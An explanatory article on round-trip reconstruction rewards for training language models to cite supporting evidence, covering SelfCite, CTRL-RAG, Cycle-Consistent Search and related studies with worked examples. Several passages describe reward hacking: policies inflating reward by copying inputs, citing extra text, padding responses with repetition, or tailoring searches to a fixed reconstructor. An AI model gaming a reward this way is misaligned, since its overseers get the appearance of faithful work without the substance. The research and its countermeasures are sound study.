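# Round-trip reconstruction as a training signal: rewarding language-model outputs that can be recovered from their cited evidence

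## What a round-trip reward is

A round-trip reward, also called a cycle-consistency reward, is a score for training language models. It is high when a second step can read what the model produced and recover the original item from it. For example, if a sentence is translated into French and back and returns more or less intact, the French probably kept its meaning. The idea is old in machine translation, and since 2025 researchers have tried using it on a newer problem, checking whether the sources a model cites support what it writes.

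Chatbots with web search, and "deep research" agents that write long reports from many web pages, attach citations to their sentences, but the cited pages often don't support those sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models. For the leading commercial ones, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But when a judge model compared each sentence with the page it cited, only 39% to 77% of the sentences passed, depending on the model. Pass rates fell with more searching. GPT-5.4's dropped from 79% to 17% as the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

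Requiring word-for-word quotations does not ensure that they fully support the claims they accompany. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully backed only 37.1% of them. Quotations that fell short usually covered part of the claim but missed a detail. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for new quotations, the share of fully backed claims rose to 85.1%. This suggests that much of the failure comes from picking the wrong evidence, which training might fix.

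There may also be a mechanical reason for it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a result by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured three open-source deep-research systems and found that citations supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed them. Graduate students who checked sentences by hand to validate the paper's automated method spent about ten minutes on each, so checking a report of a hundred sentences this way would take about two working days.

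### Claims, evidence and support

A *claim* is one statement in an output that a source can support or fail to support. Its *cited evidence* is the passages or sentences that the output names as support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives the most useful definition of *support*. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

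Their example is a short biography of George Harrison that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album came out (November 1968). The biography supports the statement that he was 25 when the album appeared, even though it doesn't state his age, because the test allows a reader to subtract. The test also requires the statement to make sense on its own. A reader can't test "he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which year is meant.

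Support can also be partial. Zhang and colleagues had their judge model choose between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction, and partial support accounted for most of the gap they found.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an output's sources support its claims, whether or not those claims are true. If the biography has the wrong birth year, an answer that repeats the error is still faithful, and one that silently corrects it from memory is not. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separate faithfulness from truth by treating the source as the reference and leaving its quality to other measures. A round-trip reward has the same limit, so even one that worked perfectly would not stop a model from relying on bad sources.

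### How a reward changes a model

A *reward* is a number that a training procedure attaches to an output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model, called the *policy*, so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Several of the round-trip methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards, whereas older methods train a second model to predict the expected reward.

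Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question, and the reward function gives them the invented scores below. Their mean is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.15. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
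|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | +0.25 | +1.67 |
| Second | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | −0.15 | −1.00 |

Every token (word or piece of a word) in the first answer gets an advantage of +1.67, and the update makes those tokens more likely in that context. The tokens of the other three answers become less likely, especially those of the fourth. To keep the update small, the procedure removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. It then moves on to new questions. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question rather than four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that large groups are common with GRPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group.

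A similarity reward therefore affects training only through score differences within the group. If all four answers score 0.80, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison, however good or bad the answers are. If the scores are 0.800, 0.788, 0.788 and 0.784, the advantages are exactly those in the table, because the division scales small gaps to the same size as large ones. The policy may therefore be learning from noise if the similarity score is noisy.

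*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a related bias in the division, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. For binary rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight as 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the question. The weight is 2 for a question the policy gets right half the time and about 4.6 for one it gets right one time in twenty. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.

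Nothing in GRPO fixes where the reward comes from. A person could supply it, or an answer key, or a round trip.

### The round trip in general form

Call the original item x. The policy turns it into something else, y. A second model, the *reconstructor*, sees y but not x and tries to produce x again. Call its attempt x′. The reward for y is the similarity of x and x′:

x → y → x′, with reward(y) = similarity(x, x′)

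*Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to chemistry, where x might be a molecule and y a description of it in English. A description earns a low reward if it is too vague to lead back to its molecule. Before training, the chemical language model in the study could recover the exact molecule from its own description only 17% of the time.

There are two ways to compute the similarity. One is to let the reconstructor write out x′ in full and then compare the texts. The other skips the writing and asks how probable the reconstructor finds the original x, given y:

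reward(y) = log p(x | y)

Kong and colleagues chose the second, averaged over the length of x. It needs one pass through the model instead of a whole generated text, and it doesn't require a definition of what makes two molecules similar. They also ran into a *shortcut*, a way to raise the reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. If the policy copies x into y, x is easy to reconstruct and the reward is very high. To counter this, they added an optional score for output in the right format, large enough to outweigh the reward from copying.

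### Two round trips through the evidence

With cited evidence there are two choices for x, and they test different things.

In the first, x is a claim and y is the set of passages cited for it. The reconstructor receives only those passages, and the reward depends on how well it can regenerate the claim. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its citation reward on this test. In the second, x is the user's question and y is what the policy's search returned. The reconstructor tries to recover the question, as in *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

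In an invented example, a user asks when the Carrow Point lighthouse first operated and who designed it. The policy searches and finds two passages. It answers that keepers first lit the lamp in 1874, citing passage A, and that Ellen Marsh designed the building, citing passage B.

Passage A: "Keepers lit the lamp of the Carrow Point lighthouse for the first time on 3 March 1874."

Passage B: "The Carrow Point lighthouse draws about forty thousand visitors a year, most of them in summer."

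The first citation is good and the second is irrelevant. In the plainest form of each test, with invented scores, the reconstructor might do this:

| Reconstructor receives | Item to recover | Reconstructor's attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | The claim about 1874 | The lamp was first lit in 1874 | 0.9 |
| Passage B | The claim about Ellen Marsh | The lighthouse is popular with summer visitors | 0.1 |
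| Passages A and B | The question | When did the lighthouse first operate, and how many people visit it? | 0.6 |

Regenerating the claims gives each citation its own score, so the faulty citation gets the low score. Rebuilding the question gives one score for the whole search. That score is mediocre here because the passages contain nothing about half of what the user wanted.

If the policy had misread passage A and written 1784, the claim score would drop because nothing in the passage leads to that year. The question score would stay at 0.6 because the reconstructor receives only the search results, not the answer. An and colleagues withhold the final answer because it tends to repeat the question. The question-rebuilding reward is therefore evidence about how well the policy searched. It bears on the faithfulness of claims only indirectly, since a model can hardly cite good passages it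 never found. Claim regeneration doesn't detect a poor search, because a claim can still follow from a poor document the policy found even if the search missed the most important one.

### Where the idea came from

Human translators have long checked their work by translating it back. Machine translation researchers first used reverse translation to create training data rather than to score translations. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) machine-translated ordinary target-language text into the source language and trained on the resulting pairs, a method called *back-translation*.

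A year later, *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) added a score to the round trip. One model translates an English sentence into French, and another translates it back. The reward for the French sentence combines how natural it is as French with the log-probability that the second model assigns to the original English. The same process also runs in the other direction. The French-to-English system started from 10% of the 12 million available sentence pairs and scored 27.50 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Ordinary systems scored 27.49 when trained on all the pairs and 22.27 when trained on the same 10%.

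That is a large gain, but the models could already translate a little before the game began. Xia and colleagues also acknowledged that whoever receives the French sentence may be unable to tell whether it is a correct translation without seeing the original.

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) later applied the round trip to images in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. Without any matched pairs, they trained one network to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras and another to turn them back, penalizing the difference between the original picture and the one that returned. The penalty was not enough by itself, because networks that left every picture unchanged would avoid it without producing any zebras. They therefore used a further network to score whether the intermediate picture looked like a real zebra. In their tests, both the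 penalty and this score mattered.

The closest precursor to the work on evidence is a method for filtering training examples. For *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) needed millions of questions with answers. One model picked a short answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a text about baseball's World Series. A second model wrote a question to fit that answer (when did the Red Sox first go to the World Series?), and a third answered the question from the passage. If the third model also gave "1903", they kept the example. Training on the filtered examples worked better than training on unfiltered ones.

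They then checked some examples by hand. Of the 46 that had passed the filter, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough that the round trip is clearly detecting some real difference in correctness, even though most of the examples that passed were wrong. This was also a milder test than training on a round-trip reward would be, because the models that wrote the examples were not being trained to pass the filter.

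### Recoverable and supported

A round-trip reward is useful mostly because it needs no reference answers or human labels. An and colleagues note that in specialized or fast-moving fields, correct answers to train on are expensive or do not exist. Kong and colleagues need only a list of molecules. Human checking looks impractical at the scale of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, so a single pass produces about nine million answers. If checking a sentence took ten minutes, checking just one in each answer would take people about a million and a half hours.

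A judge model that checks support directly would also save that labor, so the saving alone is not a reason to prefer the round trip. The case for the round trip depends on recovery being a good sign of support. It plausibly is, because recovery should fail if the passages lack the information in a claim and the reconstructor has no other way to get it.

A reconstructor can sometimes succeed without using the evidence under test. If the lighthouse had been the Eiffel Tower, the reconstructor could have named the designer from memory, even when given a passage about visitor numbers. Researchers call information that makes this possible *leakage*. It can also come from copied wording, or from hidden codes that a policy and a reconstructor might come to share.

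Recovery can mislead even when it relies on the evidence. Passage B could be replaced with "Ellen Marsh did not design the lighthouse, whatever the guidebooks claim." The new passage would contradict the claim but contain nearly all of its words, so a reward based on probability may well go up.

A statement can also be supported by its evidence but hard to recover from it. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The evidence supports the statement for a reader who knows which films make up the trilogy, but a reconstructor that sees three running times might not add them up. If it doesn't, the reward favors a policy that repeats its sources over one that draws a sound conclusion from them.

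So a claim can be recoverable or supported without being both. How often this happens after training matters more than how often it happens in ordinary text, because thousands of updates can push the policy toward whatever makes recovery easy.

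## Testing a citation by regenerating the claim from it

SelfCite is the most direct test of claim regeneration so far. Chuang and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long documents and, after each statement, lists the numbers of the document sentences that support it. To score a citation, they delete parts of the document and measure the probability the model still assigns to its statement. The same model is both policy and reconstructor, and the scoring involves no person or judge model.

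### Two scores and their sum

In their conference slides, Chuang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the question of why cacti have spines. The document explains that spines protect the plant from herbivores and help it conserve water. The model answers accordingly and cites that sentence. Call the claim r, the whole document C and the cited sentence E. The slides give these illustrative probabilities:

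| What the model can read | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Only the cited sentence (E) | 0.98 |
| The whole document (C) | 0.97 |
| The document without the cited sentence | 0.01 |

The *sufficiency score* compares the cited sentence alone with the whole document. If the citation leaves out something the model needs, the score is well below zero. Here, using natural logarithms:

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C) = log 0.98 − log 0.97 ≈ 0.01

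The *necessity score* compares the whole document with what remains after the cited sentence is gone. It is large if the model can't produce the claim without that sentence:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E) = log 0.97 − log 0.01 ≈ 4.57

The reward is the sum of the two. The term log p(r | C) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E) ≈ 4.58

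Nearly all of this reward comes from necessity. Because of the cancellation, scoring a citation takes two passes through the model instead of three.

The first remaining term, log p(r | E), is the round-trip reward in its probability form. The second subtracts the model's ability to regenerate r without the citation, which may come from another passage that contains the fact or from training.

Real scores are much closer together. On their project page, Chuang and colleagues show a statement from a summary of a government report on data privacy. The statement needs three sentences as support, and the correct three scored 0.578. The model's first attempt, which replaced one of them with an irrelevant sentence, scored 0.547. Two worse candidates scored 0.461 and 0.375. The ranking is right, but the correct citation scored only about 0.03 higher than the first attempt.

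In both passes, the reconstructor also receives the user's question and the model's earlier statements with their citations, though the formula doesn't show them. A claim that repeats something from earlier in the answer is therefore probably easy to regenerate, whatever it cites.

### Choosing citations and training on the choice

The simplest way to use the reward is *best-of-N* selection, which needs no training. The model first writes its full answer. For each statement, it then samples ten alternative citations, and the one with the highest reward replaces the original. On average, only 4.8 of the ten are distinct. Chuang and colleagues exclude candidates longer than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence.

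Best-of-N is slow because it repeats this work for every answer, so they also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They had the model answer 2,000 questions, each paired with a document, then improved the citations with best-of-N, which gave two versions of each answer with identical statements and different citations. They then used SimPO to make the improved version more probable relative to the original. SimPO is a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse outputs, but it doesn't need a frozen reference copy of the model, which frees memory for long documents.

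Unlike GRPO, this procedure uses the reward only to pick the preferred version, so a reward margin of 0.03 counts the same as a margin of 3.

### Results

Chuang and colleagues tested the model on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of five long-document datasets. They used GPT-4o to rate *citation recall*, how fully the cited text supports each statement, and *citation precision*, whether each piece of cited text contributes to that support. *Citation F1* combines the two.

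| Method | Average citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (LongCite-8B) | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best-of-N | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| SimPO | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| SimPO, then best-of-N | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite, 32 deletions | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ContextCite, 256 deletions | 68.9 | 100.8 |
| Claude Citations (commercial service) | 81.3 | 88.8 |

The reward did not use GPT-4o, so training could not have fitted the model to GPT-4o's judgments. The 5.3-point gain is therefore decent evidence that regeneration measures how well a citation supports a claim, at least well enough to choose between candidate citations for the same claim.

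Like SelfCite, ContextCite works by deleting sentences. It removes many random sets of them, records how the probability of the response changes, and fits a linear model to estimate each sentence's contribution. SelfCite beats ContextCite by about ten points, but its starting model was already five points ahead because the model's developers had fine-tuned it on 45,000 examples with citations. ContextCite ran on a general-purpose model of the same size, so the ten-point gap overstates the gain from SelfCite itself.

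In a second, fairer experiment, Chuang and colleagues taught the general-purpose model the citation format with 11,000 examples produced by ContextCite, then applied their own method. F1 rose from 65.7 to 71.5. ContextCite with 256 deletions scored 68.9, so the advantage shrinks to 2.6 points, though the trained model needs far less computation per answer.

They also tested each half of the reward separately, using best-of-N on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Selecting by necessity alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by sufficiency alone to 67.0, and by the sum to 68.8. So although necessity accounts for most of the reward in the cactus example, sufficiency was at least as useful in this test. This is probably because best-of-N depends on differences between candidates, and the candidates for a claim can differ in sufficiency even if the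 best one's sufficiency score is small. The full-document term is the same for every candidate, so selecting by sufficiency is the same as selecting by log p(r | E), the plain round-trip reward.

### The longer-citation shortcut

A model can easily raise its reward by citing more text. A longer citation is more likely to contain the evidence for the claim, and deleting it leaves less text that could support the claim instead. Best-of-N selects slightly longer citations, as the table shows. A model trained on those selections can learn to cite more text without learning which sentences support the claim.

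To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues used *length balancing*. If the rejected version of an answer cites fewer sentences than the preferred one, they add random nearby sentences to its citations. If it cites more, they remove some. The two versions then cite the same number of sentences and differ in which ones.

Without length balancing, training made the model worse than it had been at the start:

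| Model | Recall on HotpotQA | Precision | F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| SimPO with length balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| SimPO without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |

Length balancing did not remove the problem entirely. With 4,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 134.1 tokens and F1 fell to 70.3. With 8,000, citations reached 195.2 tokens and F1 fell to 64.4, about where it had started. Chuang and colleagues suspect the cause is SimPO's lack of a reference model, which would have kept the trained model closer to the data. Results improved with each of three rounds of training on 2,000 new examples scored with the updated model, although most of the gain came in the first round.

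Other kinds of reward can lead to the same shortcut. *RSAT* (2026) used a different reward to train small models to reason about tables, and one part of it favored citing sparingly. Without that part, the score for sparing citation fell from 0.992 to 0.604 in one model and from 1.000 to 0.575 in another. Faithfulness also fell, though by less. Any reward for having enough evidence probably needs to be paired with one for citing sparingly.

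### When another passage repeats the fact

Suppose a second sentence in the cactus document also explains what spines are for. If the model cites only the first, deleting it barely lowers the claim's probability, because the second is still there. Say the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.95 instead of to 0.01. The correct citation then earns log 0.98 − log 0.95, or about 0.03.

The table extends this example with invented probabilities for two other citations:

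| Citation | Probability from cited text alone | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right sentence, when no other repeats it | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.58 |
| The right sentence, when another repeats it | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Both sentences that contain the fact | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.58 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0.01 | 0.97 | −4.57 |

Best-of-N would still choose the right sentence over the irrelevant one. But it would choose both copies over either one alone, even though a reader needs only one. This may partly explain why its citations grow longer, although Chuang and colleagues did not test that.

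The problem would be worse for a reward that compares different claims, as GRPO would if it were used to train the claims. A fact that a document states three times would earn less than a fact it mentions once, even though repetition usually makes a claim safer to report, or at least no less safe.

Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), Yuan, Yao and colleagues examined 420 questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the correct evidence. A human review suggested that the true figure was nearer 30%. The rate was highest for financial reports, at 54%, because they repeat figures across several statements and summaries.

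They then hid evidence from four models. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was hidden but became wrong when every known copy was hidden. Deleting only one passage would wrongly suggest that these answers did not depend on the evidence. The percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, from a set chosen to contain copies, so they show how large the error can be when a copy is present, not how often it happens overall. ContextCite had the same problem. When copies existed, the marked passage received about a third of its usual score, while all the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally would.

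*Cited but Unused* (2026) finds that removal scores are weak at the related task of identifying where a claim came from. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model it was tested on. The paper gives a similar explanation, that a model can still produce the same value from its remaining sources or from memory.

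How much this weakens the case for SelfCite depends on what a citation is for. Chuang and colleagues want citations to identify the text that caused the model to make a statement. If two passages contain the same fact, deletion can't reveal which one the model used. But either passage will do for a reader who wants to check a claim, and GPT-4o's ratings measured support, not causation. So the evidence that SelfCite finds supporting text is better than the evidence that it finds causes.

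Yuan and colleagues propose hiding all the copies together. A model writes down the fact, searches the document for other passages that may contain it, checks each one, and hides those that do. For three models, this closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding every annotated copy, although the search missed about half of the pages with copies. The same step could fix the necessity score by deleting the cited sentences together with their duplicates. This is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues did not train on such a score. The step would also add several model calls to a reward that is attractive mainly because it needs only two.

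### The claims stay fixed

SelfCite's biggest limit is that it improves citations but not claims. Best-of-N leaves the statements unchanged. In SimPO, the preferred and rejected answers contain the same statements, so the comparison doesn't favor better-supported ones. Accordingly, GPT-4o's rating of answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8.

If the model misreads the lighthouse's date as 1784, every candidate citation scores badly, but best-of-N still picks one. It will probably pick passage A, because that passage shares most of the claim's words. The reader then gets a false claim with the most relevant citation available. This is better than an irrelevant citation, since anyone who opens passage A will notice the error.

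If the language model assigns a claim a low probability even when given the best citation, the claim is a candidate for deletion or revision. SelfCite calculates these probabilities but uses them only to rank citations.

### Asking whether the cited text is enough for the answer

One way to change the text itself is to reward a model when someone who sees only its citations could reach the right answer. A model can answer correctly and still cite text that doesn't establish the answer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) checked correct answers that four models gave from public records with word-for-word quotations. The quotation established the answer in 35 of 54 cases for Gemini, 42 of 156 for Mistral, 27 of 90 for Gemma 4 and 3 of 98 for Llama. In most of the remaining cases, the model had guessed well and attached a quotation on roughly the right topic. The paper proposes asking each question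 again while showing only the quotation, but leaves that for later work.

Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, built a test of this kind into training. Their model reasons step by step about a long document and restates facts from it, between markers, as it goes. It first imitates examples from a stronger model and then trains with GRPO on four rewards:

- *format*, for correctly formed citation markers
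- *accuracy*, for a final answer that matches the known correct one
- *traceability*, for restated facts that appear in the annotated supporting facts
- *answerability*, for restated facts from which a separate model, GPT-4o, can recover the correct answer without seeing anything else from the document

One of the paper's examples is the question of which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The trained model restates that Mills was born in Deptford and that Deptford is on the south bank of the Thames. GPT-4o could answer from those two facts, but not from the first alone. Before training, the model found the same facts, but further reasoning led it to answer "Deptford Creek".

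Answerability is a sufficiency test, but it checks whether the correct answer to the question can be recovered, not the model's own claim. The reward does not penalize a false remark along the way if the restated facts still lead to the answer. Jin and colleagues want citations that are sufficient for each intermediate inference, but the reward checks all of them together against the final answer.

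Adding the rewards one after another gave these average scores for answer quality on five datasets:

| Rewards | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Format and accuracy | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| Plus traceability | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| Plus answerability | 55.3 | 58.4 |

Adding the traceability reward alone lowered the scores slightly. Adding the answerability reward as well raised them above the scores from the two basic rewards, but by less than one point in both models. The finished models also restated fewer facts than earlier methods, and those facts matched the annotated evidence better. For the larger model, the match rose from 45.1 with the best earlier method to 51.0, while the number of restated facts fell from 25 to 7. The published comparisons do not show how much of this improvement came from the answerability reward and how much from imitating the stronger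 model.

The method also needs correct answers and annotated supporting facts for every training question, so it loses the main advantage of a round trip, which is training without such labels.

*AWM* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that take notes while reading long documents. It ranks correct answers higher when the notes are sufficient to answer the question, and ranks a wrong answer with sufficient notes above a complete failure. Under GRPO, a correct answer with inadequate notes gets a positive advantage while most attempts fail, but a negative one once the model improves enough that most attempts are correct and well supported.

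### Training the claims

No published study appears to have trained a model's claims by regenerating them from the text they cite. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It applied a version of the necessity score to a model's whole response and trained the model with GRPO, so the claims themselves could change.

Each training question comes with a set of documents, some labeled as supporting the answer and the rest irrelevant. The model writes a response y. The researchers calculate the response's log-probability with all the documents D present and then again with one supporting document missing. They repeat this for each supporting document and keep the largest drop:

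drop = log p(y | question, D) − log p(y | question, D without the most important supporting document)

If the drop is below a threshold, the reward is zero, so a response that the model could have written just as easily without the evidence gets no reward. Otherwise, the reward is the drop divided by the square root of the response's length in tokens.

The length term is meant to prevent another shortcut. The drop is a sum over tokens, so a longer response can collect more of it. When Tan and colleagues left out the correction, the model quickly learned to write repetitive text up to the maximum length. Dividing by the full length overcorrected and slowed learning. When they divided by the square root of the length, responses grew longer for a while and then leveled off.

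Two further steps adapt the reward to GRPO. The first keeps only questions for which the log-probabilities vary widely, which reduces the risk of scaling up noise. The second removes the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, because the reward pushes the model to change the same probabilities that the penalty holds in place. Without the penalty, there is less to restrain the model if it finds another shortcut.

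They measured faithfulness with PRGB, a benchmark that replaces real information with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory. The table gives accuracy in percent. Every model started from the same kind of supervised fine-tuning, and "combined" multiplies the evidence reward by the accuracy reward.

| Model | Fine-tuned only | Accuracy reward | Evidence reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
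| 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, without reasoning | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| 30 billion parameters, with reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 30 billion parameters, without reasoning | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

The evidence reward beat the accuracy reward by up to 3.6 points and tied with it in one case. This is encouraging, especially since the evidence reward on its own doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. However, it requires labels for the supporting documents, and a benchmark that scores short answers doesn't measure what share of the claims in a longer response are supported.

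Tan and colleagues also warn of "faithfully wrong" responses, which accurately repeat an erroneous document. To discourage these, their combined reward is zero for a wrong answer. Like REFACT, this reward requires a known correct answer for each question.

This differs from training on cited evidence in three ways. The reward tests the labeled documents rather than the ones the response cites, so a response could cite the wrong document without losing reward. It gives one score to the whole response, so a well-supported sentence can make up for an unsupported one. It also doesn't test whether the evidence would be enough by itself. The repeated-passage problem should affect this reward too, since deleting one of two documents with the same fact leaves the other. SelfCite's reward does test sufficiency, and it scores each claim separately. Using that reward to train claims would be a natural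 next experiment, though a policy might then raise it by copying the cited sentences.

### From a passage back to its source

The reverse step can be trained too. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read a passage from a scientific paper with its citation hidden and search an academic database for the paper it cited. In round-trip terms, the hidden source is x, the passage is y, and the model being trained is the reconstructor. Training used GRPO with eight sampled searches per passage, each rewarded with 1 if it ended at the right paper and 0 if it didn't.

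After training on 350 passages, a 4-billion-parameter model identified the right paper for 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%. On biomedical papers, a field absent from the training data, it improved from 42.9% to 54.1%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model recognized it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training.

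A reconstructor like this could reward a writer for statements specific enough to identify their source, although Choi and colleagues did not try it. The reward would not measure whether the source supports the statement, because a sentence that reports the opposite of what a paper found can identify that paper as easily as an accurate one. Choi and colleagues' own reward checks only whether the model found the paper that the original author cited, and they treat checking the claim against that paper as a separate stage.

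## Testing a search by rebuilding the question from its results

SelfCite can only choose among sentences the model already has. If a search agent never finds the passage that answers the user's question, even its best citation will be poor. Cycle-Consistent Search, which An and colleagues developed at Meta and UCLA, trains the search itself by rebuilding the user's question from the search results.

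Researchers usually train search agents with reference answers. In Search-R1, the main comparison here, a model alternates between reasoning and searching and earns a reward if its final answer matches the reference. *Search-R1* (2025) reports average improvements of 41% and 20% for two models over standard retrieval methods. Cycle-Consistent Search uses similar training but needs only the questions.

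### From the question to a search record and back

For each training question, the procedure is:

1. The policy writes a search query, reads up to ten snippets from the search engine, and either searches again or stops. It has a budget of four actions.
2. The policy writes its final answer.
3. A filter deletes the final answer and replaces names in the queries with generic tags. It leaves the search results unchanged.
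4. The reconstructor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the filtered record and writes its best guess at the original question.
5. An embedding model turns the original question and the guess into vectors, which point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

The policy makes five attempts at each question, and GRPO compares their rewards. The reconstructor stays frozen, so training changes only the policy.

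The reconstructor is instructed not to fill gaps from memory and to return "N/A" if the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, or if the record fits several questions equally well. "N/A" resembles no question, so these searches should receive little reward. The reconstructor therefore partly judges the evidence. An and colleagues varied what the reconstructor receives but not these instructions, so their experiments don't separate the value of reconstruction from the value of this judgment.

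### The mutual-information argument

An and colleagues justify the reward with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a user is equally likely to ask any of eight questions. Identifying the right one takes three yes-or-no answers, so the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is 3 bits. If a search record narrows the eight questions to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the record has provided 2 bits of information about the question. Writing Q for the question and T for the search record:

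I(Q; T) = H(Q) − H(Q | T)

The first term, H(Q), is the uncertainty before anyone reads the record. It depends only on what users ask, so training can't change it. The policy can increase the mutual information only by reducing H(Q | T), the uncertainty that remains afterward. That is the same as maximizing the average of

log p(q | τ)

where q is the question behind a particular record τ. Up to this point the argument is exact.

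The mutual information between a question q and a search record τ has to be approximated because nobody can calculate p(q | τ), the true probability that the policy was answering q when it produced τ. An and colleagues substitute the probability that a fixed reconstructor assigns to q given τ. On average, the reconstructor's log-probability can't exceed the true one, so the substitution gives a lower bound on the mutual information. But the policy can raise this bound without adding any information to the record, by searching in ways that suit that reconstructor.

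The filter is another departure. It is necessary because a policy can paste the whole question into the search box, and the record then contains all the information in the question even if the results are useless.

Finally, the training reward contains no probability. The reconstructor writes one question, and cosine similarity replaces log p(q | τ). No result in the paper links the two quantities, so the case for the reward depends on the experiments.

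Better approximations would still leave a more basic gap. The argument is about information on the question, while the user wants information on the answer. Writing A for the answer, the more relevant quantity is

I(A; T | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, T)

How well a search record identifies the question is separate from how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question. A record can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. If each query is well aimed but the last page leaves out the figure the user wanted, the record may identify the question almost perfectly and still not answer it. The "N/A" instruction is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if the reconstructor detects the omission. Measuring information about the answer directly would normally require a reference answer, which An and colleagues are trying to do without.

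### A complete, a truncated and a misdirected search

An and colleagues illustrate their idea with a question about the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. The table shows their three example searches. The last row shows plausible reconstructions, added here for illustration.

| | Complete | Truncated | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | The architect is Adrian Smith | The architect is Adrian Smith | The chief structural engineer is William F. Baker |
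| Second search | Smith's birthplace is Chicago | Smith's birthplace is Chicago | Baker's birthplace is Fulton, Missouri |
| Third search | Chicago has about 2.7 million people | None | Fulton has about 12,000 people |
| Plausible reconstruction | What is the population of the birthplace of the Burj Khalifa's architect? | Where was the architect of the Burj Khalifa born? | What is the population of the birthplace of the Burj Khalifa's chief structural engineer? |

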